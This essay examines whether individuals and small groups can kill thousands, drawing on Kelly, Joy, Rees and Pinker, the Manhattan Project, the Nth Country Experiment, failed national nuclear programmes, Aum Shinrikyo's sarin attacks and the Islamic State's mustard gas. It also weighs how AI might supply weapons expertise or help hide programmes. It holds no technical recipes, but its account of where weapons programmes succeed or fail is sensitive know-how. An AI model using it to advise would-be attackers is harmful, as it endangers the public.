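Most lone attackers kill few people or none. War on the Rocks cites data from the sociologist Ramón Spaaij in which lone attacks killed an average of 0.62 people, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Spaaij's data end before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, but including that attack would still leave the average for lone attacks lower.

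The worst cases are a better guide to catastrophe than averages, though. Kelly looked through Wikipedia's list of rampage killers and found none who had killed more than 100 people. At least two people outside the usual idea of a rampage have killed more than that. A man in Daegu, South Korea, killed 192 people in 2003, and the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner killed the 149 others on board in 2015. Both tolls are within Kelly's "several hundred". As far as the public record shows, nobody acting alone has killed thousands of people in one attack.

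This is evidence for a ceiling, but it's weaker than it looks. Death tolls reflect what attackers wanted as well as what they could do, and few lone attackers seem to have made a serious attempt to kill thousands. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* attempts without a success, the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 3/*n*. A thousand serious attempts without a success would put the chance below 0.3%, but a dozen would only put it below 25%. Either limit would apply only to attackers with the same tools as those who failed.

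Kelly's wording is also stronger than his evidence. He says that the individual's power to kill has not *increased*, not just that it has not reached the thousands. The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* describes work by Alexander Kott, a US Army researcher, who compared the firepower of land weapons since 1300 after allowing for their weight. In the modern era it has doubled about every 30 years, which is roughly a tenfold increase per century. One man can now kill dozens of people in seconds, which no medieval archer could do.

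Broader measures show far more growth. The Strategist's *(Another) graph of the week* (2012) combines a weapon's energy, speed of delivery and accuracy into one number, which rose a hundred-million-fold in the 20th century. Deaths have not risen in proportion, partly because armies spread their soldiers ever more thinly over the battlefield, so neither measure is a direct guide to the number of people killed. Still, it is hard to maintain that individuals are no more dangerous than they were 2,000 years ago. The more defensible version of Kelly's theorem is that the harm one person can do has grown but has so far stopped short of thousands of deaths.

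### Writers who expect individuals to become more dangerous

Kelly was arguing against a view that was already common when he wrote in 2012. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called it "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics posed a different threat from earlier weapons because they would need no large facilities and their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-replicating machine or organism can multiply after its maker has finished work.

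This directly challenges Kelly's first reason. If a weapon multiplies by itself, how many people it kills no longer depends on how many people cooperated. Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in 17 years. Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." A quarter of a century later, no individual has caused a disaster of the kind Joy described, and self-replicating robots remain hypothetical. His argument is stronger for biology, where self-replication is ordinary.

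In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees bet on a similar prediction, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees describes the real nightmare as a "deranged loner" with biological expertise who doesn't care who becomes infected.

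Pinker argues that motive and ability rarely coincide in one person, which Amodei grants, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees answers, much as Amodei does, that a single success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. Pinker and Rees both accept that such catastrophes are unlikely but not astronomically so, and their remaining disagreement is about how unlikely they are.

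The bet could not have settled that. The two men had excluded natural pandemics, and when the bet ended they agreed to postpone a decision because they couldn't rule out that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. It was still undecided in June 2021. Even a clear win for Pinker would have shown little. If the true risk had been 2% a year, which is alarmingly high, there would still have been about a 70% chance of 18 years passing without a disaster.

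Other writers in this tradition are more concerned with how many people can attack than with how many one attacker can kill. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and Blum ask how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". They group networked computers, biotechnology and robotics together as "technologies of mass empowerment". The grouping is useful for their main subject, what happens to the state when it loses its near-monopoly on security. It's less useful for judging catastrophic weapons, because someone who can empty a bank account on another continent has gained reach but not the power to kill thousands.

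In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin contrasts "closed" technological revolutions with "open" ones. Nuclear weapons and radar belonged to a closed revolution, in which high cost, technical difficulty and secrecy let scientific and military elites restrict access. Dynamite, which belonged to an open one, spread through ordinary commerce and, in her account, helped start modern terrorism in the late 19th century. She thinks today's digital technologies resemble dynamite, and that small groups can now mobilise followers, strike at a distance and coordinate complicated systems, all of which used to require a national army.

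Cronin's history supports her claim that open technologies spread political violence, but it doesn't show that they produce catastrophic weapons. Dynamite allowed anarchists to attack on almost every continent, but no anarchist killed thousands of people with it. The weapons in her account that could kill that many were closed technologies. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book on the subject, the political scientist Deborah Avant raises a different objection. The features that attract terrorists to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everybody else, including people working on protection. Avant adds that new technology also helps states do harm, which a theory centred on terrorists can leave out.

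The total harm from lone actors is the number of attacks multiplied by the average harm of each. Wittes, Blum and Cronin mostly give reasons to expect more attacks, while Kelly's ceiling applies to the harm of each attack, so they can all be right. Joy and Rees directly contradict Kelly, and their case depends almost entirely on biology.

### Attack and defence

A related argument is that new technology rarely changes how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Computing became millions of times cheaper after the 1970s, and neither hackers nor defenders won a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome fell from billions of dollars to less than $1,000 without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords to bombers.

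The figures for war deaths are weaker evidence than they seem. A global death rate doesn't measure the offence-defence balance, which describes a contest between two particular opponents, usually over territory. Strong defences can even raise deaths by prolonging a war, as they did in the First World War. A flat average can also hide a change in the deadliest wars. Wars that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people were unknown before 1600, and several have happened in each century since. A few enormous wars dominate the totals, so it's unclear whether this is a trend or bad luck.

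Even a perfectly stable balance between attack and defence would be of limited comfort when the attacker is one person. The usual explanation for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers, so both have reason to develop better defences. Someone willing to die in the attack has nothing to defend. The balance can also stay level while attack and defence both become more powerful. People who have the new defences are then about as safe as before, while those without them are in more danger.

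## Nuclear weapons and the need for fissile material

Nuclear weapons fit the argument better than any other kind of catastrophic weapon. The basic physics has been public since 1945, yet only ten states have ever built a bomb, and no private group is known to have come close. Most states never tried. For those that did, the main obstacle has been fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Neither occurs naturally in a usable form, so a country has to manufacture the material in plants that have been expensive, slow to build and hard to hide.

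### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.89 billion of spending up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, the two sites that made the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84% of it. Excluding Oak Ridge's laboratory, headquarters and utilities, the production plants still accounted for 74%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first bombs, accounted for 4%.

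In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more of an industrial project than a scientific one. Nearly three-quarters of the money seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs, so the Americans were mostly paying for a system that could keep making bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the country had needed its scientists to make the bomb, but that they could not have made it alone. Wellerstein explains Germany's failure in the same way. Its physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to industrial production.

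The workforce was just as lopsided. By Wellerstein's reading of the personnel records, Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most when the whole project had 125,000. The project had grown to that size in 22 months, from little more than a plan on paper. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and labour force to those of the American car industry. The Soviet Union already knew that a bomb would work, but it still needed about 600,000 people, according to estimates Wellerstein has seen. That is close to the roughly 610,000 people the Americans had hired by the end of 1946.

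These figures overstate the minimum because the United States was in a hurry and built several kinds of plant at once without knowing which would work. Later programmes needed far less. But they all had to pay for a way of producing fissile material before they had a single bomb, so the low price per kilotonne of an American warhead is irrelevant to a newcomer.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. To test whether a lack of knowledge would stop such a state, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. They were asked in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the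 National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory kept the three apart from its own weapons designers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give anything away.

Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. It took nearly three, but the physicists worked part-time and spent about three person-years in total. They then learned that they had succeeded. Dobson said that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

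By 1967, a few capable people could work out on paper what Los Alamos had needed many of the world's best physicists to discover. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research to read. If explicit knowledge was no longer the main barrier by then, an AI system that supplied the same knowledge today would remove much less of the difficulty than it might seem to.

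The experiment doesn't show that anyone could design a bomb. When officials asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested they wouldn't have, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had access to Livermore's computers. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested the design but not the practical skill of making one.

It also left out the fissile material. According to one appendix to the report, producing the plutonium would be the "major expense" of a small country's weapon. The author estimated that production plants for a small arsenal would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Adjusted for inflation, $60 million was about 2% of what the Americans had spent on Oak Ridge and Hanford. Many governments, and even some very rich individuals, could afford that, but the estimate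 was made on paper and assumed a competent organisation.

### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that later nuclear weapons programmes had been slower and less successful than earlier ones, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread since the 1960s. All seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had started one since then, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had built a bomb, and they took about 17 years on average.

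Although there are only 17 cases, this is unlikely to be chance. If the starting date made no difference, the probability that all seven countries without a bomb would be in the later group is about 1 in 160. (This counts Iran, whose programme Hymans considered unresolved. Iran still had no bomb when Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in 2025.)

| Programme | Time | Help from abroad | Result |
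|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 years after the war | Detailed description of the American bomb from a spy | First test in 1949 |
| China | About 10 years | Soviet assistance in the early years | First test in 1964 |
| South Africa | 1970s and 1980s | Little with the bomb itself | Six bombs, later dismantled |
| Pakistan | From 1972 | Technology from Europe, and reportedly a bomb design and material from China | First tests in 1998 |
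| Iraq | 1981–1991 | Equipment from foreign suppliers | No weapons-grade uranium |
| Libya | Decades, until 2003 | Everything that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had for sale | Abandoned |
| North Korea | Decades | Technology from Khan | Weak first test in 2006, stronger ones later |

Hymans blames management. A nuclear programme needs many scientists and technicians to cooperate and be honest about problems, which they do best when their bosses respect their professional judgement. Even Stalin left his physicists considerable autonomy. Most later programmes were in countries with weak civil services, whose rulers tried to get results through fear and greed.

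Iraq is his clearest example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the programme. He set the scientists against one another, made them repeat work that others had finished and kept demanding that they change their approach. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the teams, how long it would take to get a key machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but, afraid to say so, answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on the first test.

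By 1991, after ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. After the Gulf War, inspectors found so much good equipment there that Hymans thinks a motivated, professional team could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years. Libya did even worse. Much of the equipment it bought was still in packing crates when inspectors arrived.

Money does not explain which nuclear programmes succeeded. China succeeded despite a famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Hymans also gives air strikes little credit for stopping programmes. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 persuaded Saddam to commit to a weapons project and made his scientists more determined. A discussion of Hymans's book by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes similar evidence from Yugoslavia and Argentina that programmes tend to fail when nobody directs them towards specific, realistic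 goals.

The strongest rival explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Hymans replies that export controls and inspections became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. But the treaty came into force in 1970, the year he uses to divide his cases, and it could have had an effect without strict enforcement. It gave governments a reason to hide their programmes, and secrecy slows any large project. It also gave well-organised countries a reason not to start. About ten advanced members of the treaty know how to produce fissile material and have not built weapons. If countries like these did not try to build weapons after 1970, the countries that did try would have had a lower success rate even if no country's management had become worse.

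It is also easy to call a programme badly managed once it has failed, and Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. North Korea is difficult for his argument to explain. In 2012 he could point out that its first test had fizzled and its second had not worked properly, but by 2017 it had tested a bomb many times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Bad management seems to delay a determined state but may not stop it.

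The management and material explanations are largely compatible, because Iraq's and Libya's managers failed to produce the fissile material. This supports the third step of the argument, that materials, skill and organisation matter more than information. Obeidi's estimate of two years was also information, but it didn't help the programme because he was afraid to pass it on.

### Can the skill be lost?

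In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what people often say. In their view, building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people, as well as textbook physics. If those people die without training successors, their knowledge is lost, and a later generation with only the textbook physics would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

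Their evidence is that copying the bomb took about as long as inventing it. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The original designers also underestimated the problem. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed thousands of staff.

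The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry after the war had devastated the country. Its bomb could have taken four years even if Fuchs had passed on every skill at Los Alamos. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the plutonium required a massive effort but think that the missing skills mattered too.

Pakistan is a better test, if the reports are true. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis, who wrote the paper, thinks this did little to speed Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. If he is right, a lack of skill can hold up a programme that already has some material. But Pakistan wanted its own production line, which a gift of uranium would not have sped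 up.

Dennis also describes how Livermore's first two bombs failed in the 1950s, although the laboratory had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the bomb. However, Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials very different from those of Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence of the difficulty of innovation than of copying.

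The same is true of the finding that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. Each takes about ten years to train and is needed mainly to judge how small changes will affect an advanced warhead. A country that lost these designers would struggle to make a state-of-the-art weapon but might still make a sufficient one. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that their research does not rule out somebody putting together a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa to some extent did.

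Tacit knowledge can also become less important with time. In the 1930s almost nobody could build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without help from someone who had trained at the Berkeley laboratory where it was invented. Today companies can buy an accelerator as a finished product, with much of that skill built into the machine. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it. This conclusion fits the historical record better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling a system of materials, institutions and expertise, and changing what nuclear weapons mean to people.

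### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda is the best-known private group to have wanted a nuclear weapon, and it made almost no progress. Before the attacks of September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist whom Pakistan's nuclear programme had dismissed for his militant views. Mahmood showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have fissile material already, but this was almost certainly false, and al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste instead.

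The group had a motive, some money and contact with a nuclear scientist, but it had no fissile material and no way to make any. However, looking back on the Nth Country Experiment after 2001, Selden thought terrorists could develop a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

The need for production plants is a barrier to groups that lack them only if states also guard the fissile material already produced. A group that obtained this material would not need an industry of its own. This is why Mackenzie and Spinardi warn against complacency about the spread of fissile material, even though they emphasize the importance of skill.

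### Why it matters that others can see the plants

The infrastructure a nuclear programme needs is a barrier partly because it is expensive and partly because other countries can see it and try to stop the programme. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that producing fissile material either gives off detectable emissions or requires large, visible facilities. Assembling the weapon is much harder to observe. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrate on the material, and governments supplement the inspections with their own satellite images and intelligence.

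This protection depends on good monitoring. Iraq hid most of its programme from inspectors in the 1980s. Its discovery in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers, but only in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog count four clear clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but their count can't include any that stayed hidden.

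Detecting a programme does not always stop it. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence could follow South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail, but South Africa still built its bombs. North Korea continued its programme through decades of pressure. A government can endure sanctions and threaten to retaliate if attacked. A private group can do neither, and the police can arrest its members, so the need for visible plants is a much stronger barrier to groups than to states.

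This barrier exists partly by luck. If the laws of physics had allowed what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "easy nukes", bombs that people could make from common materials, there would have been no fissile material plants to monitor.

### What AI could change

Bajema and Zarka consulted experts about the next five to ten years and reported their conclusions on nuclear weapons under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". The experts concluded that AI may make parts of a weapons programme more efficient, but it cannot itself produce uranium or plutonium, and the overall cost and risk of a programme stay much the same. Better chatbots would do little to change this conclusion, because a country with flawless advice would still need a plant to produce the material.

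Allison and Herzog are more worried, arguing that AI could reduce the need for experienced specialists and, together with other new technologies, make a programme smaller and harder to find. On this view, a country would still need plants to produce fissile material, but those plants might no longer reveal the programme.

One model describes a race between the technologies that help a country hide a programme and those that help others find it. Detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. If detection is well ahead, it finds almost every secret programme. If concealment is well ahead, the chance of discovery drops to 10%, an assumed minimum because something can always go wrong for the country that is hiding. Limits on materials and physics cap the concealment score at 120.

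They assume that a state somewhere in the world attempts a secret programme once every 20 years on average. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts, *R*. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*). For example, if *R* is 0.40, the probability is 33%.

The three scenarios differ in how quickly concealment improves. In "Limited AI" it doubles about every three years at first, in "Disruptive AI" every 25 months and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. Allison and Herzog also vary two assumptions. One is a "moonshot", in which governments make three large improvements to detection in the first six years instead of two modest ones in seven. The other is opportunism, in which up to four times as many states try once concealment is far ahead of detection.

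| Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | Basic case | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

On these assumptions, better detection works well if AI progress is slow or moderate, but hardly at all if it is very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the very fast case, governments would do better to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

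They call the model a heuristic rather than a prediction, and the percentages deserve little weight. At one attempt every 20 years, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade is already 39%. Because the chance of detection never falls below 10% in the model, the result without opportunism cannot exceed 36%, whatever AI does. The 33% for Transformative AI is close to that maximum, so it mostly reflects the assumption that concealment will outpace detection.

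Even the mildest scenario is rather pessimistic. It extends the trends of 2000 to 2020, and concealment overtakes detection after little more than six years. Yet Allison and Herzog believe that detection still had a clear lead in 2025, after two decades of those trends. The fastest scenario takes its seven-month doubling time from measurements of AI capabilities, but there is no obvious reason why a country's ability to hide a factory should grow at the same rate.

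One of the policy claims also seems mistaken. The paper says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in its own formula, the risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall only from 90% to 85%, so the risk would fall by about 6%.

More importantly, a secret programme can go undetected and still fail to produce a bomb, as Iraq's did after concealing most of its work for ten years. If most secret programmes continued to fail, as Iraq's and Libya's did, the chance of a new nuclear power emerging unnoticed would be well below the figures in the table. However, the model leaves out states like South Africa and North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons after others had discovered their programmes.

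The paper is more convincing on timing. Companies improve general-purpose AI continuously because it makes money, while governments have usually improved detection after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq. New detection tools can then sit unused for years because of bureaucracy and worries about sovereignty. AI can also help with detection. The IAEA already uses it for monitoring and inspections, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. But somebody has to pay for these tools and get governments to agree to their use.

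It is less clear whether AI would help with the management problems that ruined many programmes. Allison and Herzog cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who expects weak institutions to struggle with AI much as they did with earlier technologies. They reply that AI is different because it is a mass-market product, so most countries will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone force.

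That is a good answer to the worry that a country would lack skilled users, but it doesn't deal with a boss like Kamel. An AI system might have estimated that the machine would take two years, but he could have ignored the estimate as easily as he intimidated Obeidi. AI would make a bigger difference if it replaced many of the specialists, because a programme would then depend less on the goodwill of frightened employees, although the programme would still have to build and run the plants.

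## Chemical weapons and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical weapons are a harder case for the argument than nuclear ones, because neither the science nor the industry behind them is rare. Armies used poison gas for much of the First World War, and German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles, in the 1930s. Every industrial country makes toxic chemicals for ordinary purposes. Yet no private group has killed thousands of people with a chemical weapon, which suggests that old science and a widespread industry are not enough to do it.

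Many others have attempted smaller chemical attacks. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review that the US Congress asked for, cites data on a hundred perpetrators who used or pursued chemical weapons, with incidents in 47 countries between 1990 and 2017. The committee thought the wide availability of starting materials and instructions had lowered the barriers, but also called the technical barriers to making nerve agents "extremely high". Both can be true, because a weapon that kills thousands is much harder to make than a chemical that hurts people.

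### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried harder than any other private group to build chemical weapons. The fullest account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

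Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Most of its followers were in Russia. Most worldwide estimates given to US Senate investigators ranged from 40,000 to 60,000, according to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the cult's assets at more than $1 billion, as much as Iraq spent on ten years of failed nuclear work. Aum spent only a small part of this on weapons, but Bleek puts that part in the millions of dollars.

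The cult recruited heavily among science graduates, and its chemists had advanced degrees. The head of its biological programme had studied agriculture and veterinary medicine, then virology at doctoral level. Another senior member was a physician.

Aum turned to mass killing after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Asahara had predicted an apocalypse that his followers would survive, and he now decided that they should start it. Some of the cult's ideas were far-fetched. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

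About a dozen leaders ran the weapons programmes and carried out the attacks themselves. Ordinary members helped staff the production buildings, often without knowing what they were for, much like the workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The leaders had little chance of leaving. They had all taken part in serious crimes, and in 1989 the cult had killed a member who wanted to go. Kelly argues that cooperation breeds resistance, but such resistance gave Japan little protection. The cult had thousands of members and kept its secret for about five years because only a few of them knew it.

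### Five years of weapons work

The biological programme began in 1990. Aum produced large amounts of what it believed to be botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and used it against targets including two American naval bases and Japan's parliament. Nobody became ill and the police didn't notice. One member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

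That autumn, police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities, although the police knew nothing about either. It resumed biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax, apparently on Asahara's whim. Attacks in 1993 also failed to harm anyone. Neighbours of one cult building complained about a foul smell, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

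The cult's chemical programme started in earnest in 1993, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018). Within about a year the cult could make several kilograms of sarin at a time, which the National Academies call remarkable because such work would ordinarily need a state's backing. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were hearing a case against the cult. The judges survived, but several of their neighbours died.

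By the end of 1994, the police had good reason to suspect Aum. They had found a chemical trace of sarin in soil near one of its buildings and knew that it had bought large quantities of relevant chemicals. But they held back because Japanese law protected registered religious groups from investigation, no law banned making chemical weapons, and Aum tended to sue its critics. On 20 March 1995, expecting a raid, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour.

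Death counts vary, partly because some victims died of their injuries much later. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 deaths for Matsumoto and Tokyo together. The World's *30 years since Japan’s worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) gives 14 for Tokyo, and The Strategist gives eight for Matsumoto, which would total 22.

The number of injured is less certain. Ahmed (2025) writes that more than 5,000 people sought medical care after the Tokyo attack. The National Academies count 3,227 people who went to hospital, 493 of whom were admitted. They also quote a press report that the hospitals coped well with the people who were really injured, and that the pressure came from frightened people. The common figure of 5,000 or 6,000 injured therefore suggests that the cult managed to use more sarin than it did.

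### How close did Aum come?

Aum's main chemical plant was out of service when the cult attacked Tokyo in March 1995. The cult had built it to make sarin on a fairly large scale, but an accident had shut it down the previous summer.

People have drawn opposite lessons from Aum's record. Aum had its own scientists and more money than almost any other terrorist group, and it worked for years without police interference. Yet it killed about 20 people with chemical weapons and nobody with biological ones. Its attack on the Tokyo subway helped convince several prominent Americans that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts about 25 years after Aum was active, by which time they had not come true.

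The Strategist, by contrast, argues that with "only a little more time or luck" the cult could have killed tens of thousands. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation likewise wrote in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics had prevented far more damage. He added that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart".

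Japan's police were so passive that Aum might well have had more time. But its main plant had already stood idle for months, and the claim about tens of thousands of deaths assumes that the plant would have worked and that the cult could have used its output. Aum's other activities give little reason to accept those assumptions.

Better advice would probably have changed the outcome in one respect. The cult's specialists were mostly young, and some were working outside their own fields. In late 1994 Aum tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers. An AI system that could stand in for such an engineer would have given the cult expertise it had been unable to get despite having a billion dollars.

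But Aum also ignored information it already had. Members tested their botulinum product on mice, which were unharmed, but the cult attacked with it anyway. CNAS reports that leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to win Asahara's favour. Iraqi scientists similarly told Hussein Kamel what he wanted to hear. A chatbot could have told a junior member that the product was useless, but the tests on mice had already shown that.

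Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one of the problems in its biological programme, others would still have made it fail, and he stresses how much practical skill the cult lacked. Help with a single problem would therefore have achieved little. Help with all of them could have achieved much more, and a general-purpose AI system might be able to provide that where a single recruit could not. Bleek finds grounds for "both comfort and concern" in the case, because much of the failure was due to bungling and a later group may bungle less.

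Police pressure also mattered more than the police realised. Danzig calls their pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", yet their occasional visits and arrests made Aum shelve its programmes several times. A fraud case over land set the cult back by more than a year. The risk of detection can therefore slow a group even when its work goes undetected, and better scientific advice would do little to change that.

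### States and the Islamic State

Some states have killed with chemical weapons on the scale that Aum imagined. In the First World War, armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents and killed around 90,000 people. That is more than a tonne per death, although many of the soldiers had masks.

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for much of their 1980–1988 war. It later told United Nations inspectors that it had made nearly 4,000 tonnes of agents, in a large state enterprise with its own factories, budget and foreign suppliers. In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, the clearest modern case of such an attack killing thousands at once.

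Syria declared a chemical weapons stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from about 300 to more than 1,400. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

The Islamic State is the best test of what a private group can do with much greater resources than Aum's. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) describes it as the first non-state group to develop a banned chemical agent and combine it with battlefield munitions. The agent was mustard gas, which armies first used in 1917, and the group's version was weaker than theirs. Production seems to have stopped when the group lost the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2017, though American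 intelligence believed it had set up a new chemical weapons cell in Syria.

| | Organisation | Amount of agent | Deaths in the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | State enterprise, about a decade | Nearly 4,000 tonnes made | 3,200–5,000 |
| Syria | State programme, several decades | About 1,300 tonnes declared | About 300 to over 1,400 |
| Islamic State | 30,000 fighters and captured cities | Unknown, of low quality | Very few |
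| Aum Shinrikyo | A dozen leaders, 10,000 members in Japan | Kilograms at a time | 13 or 14 |

In April 2017, a nerve agent attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun killed around 90 people, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government. By comparison, an Islamic State chemical attack in Mosul the same month injured several soldiers, according to Iraqi officials (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

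These cases differ in more than scale. Halabja was full of unprotected civilians, while the Islamic State often attacked soldiers. States also had trained forces and could try again after a failure. But the difference in deaths is so large that it is hard to explain without the difference in industrial capacity. The Islamic State's case also suggests that money and recruits are not enough. The group needed a city where it could work openly, and its enemies could retake that city.

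### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Aum broke no Japanese law simply by making sarin, a gap that the Chemical Weapons Convention closed. The treaty, which came into force in 1997 and has more than 190 members, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must destroy any chemical weapons they have, open relevant parts of their chemical industry to inspectors and restrict trade in listed chemicals. They must also make it a crime for private citizens to do what the treaty bans governments from doing.

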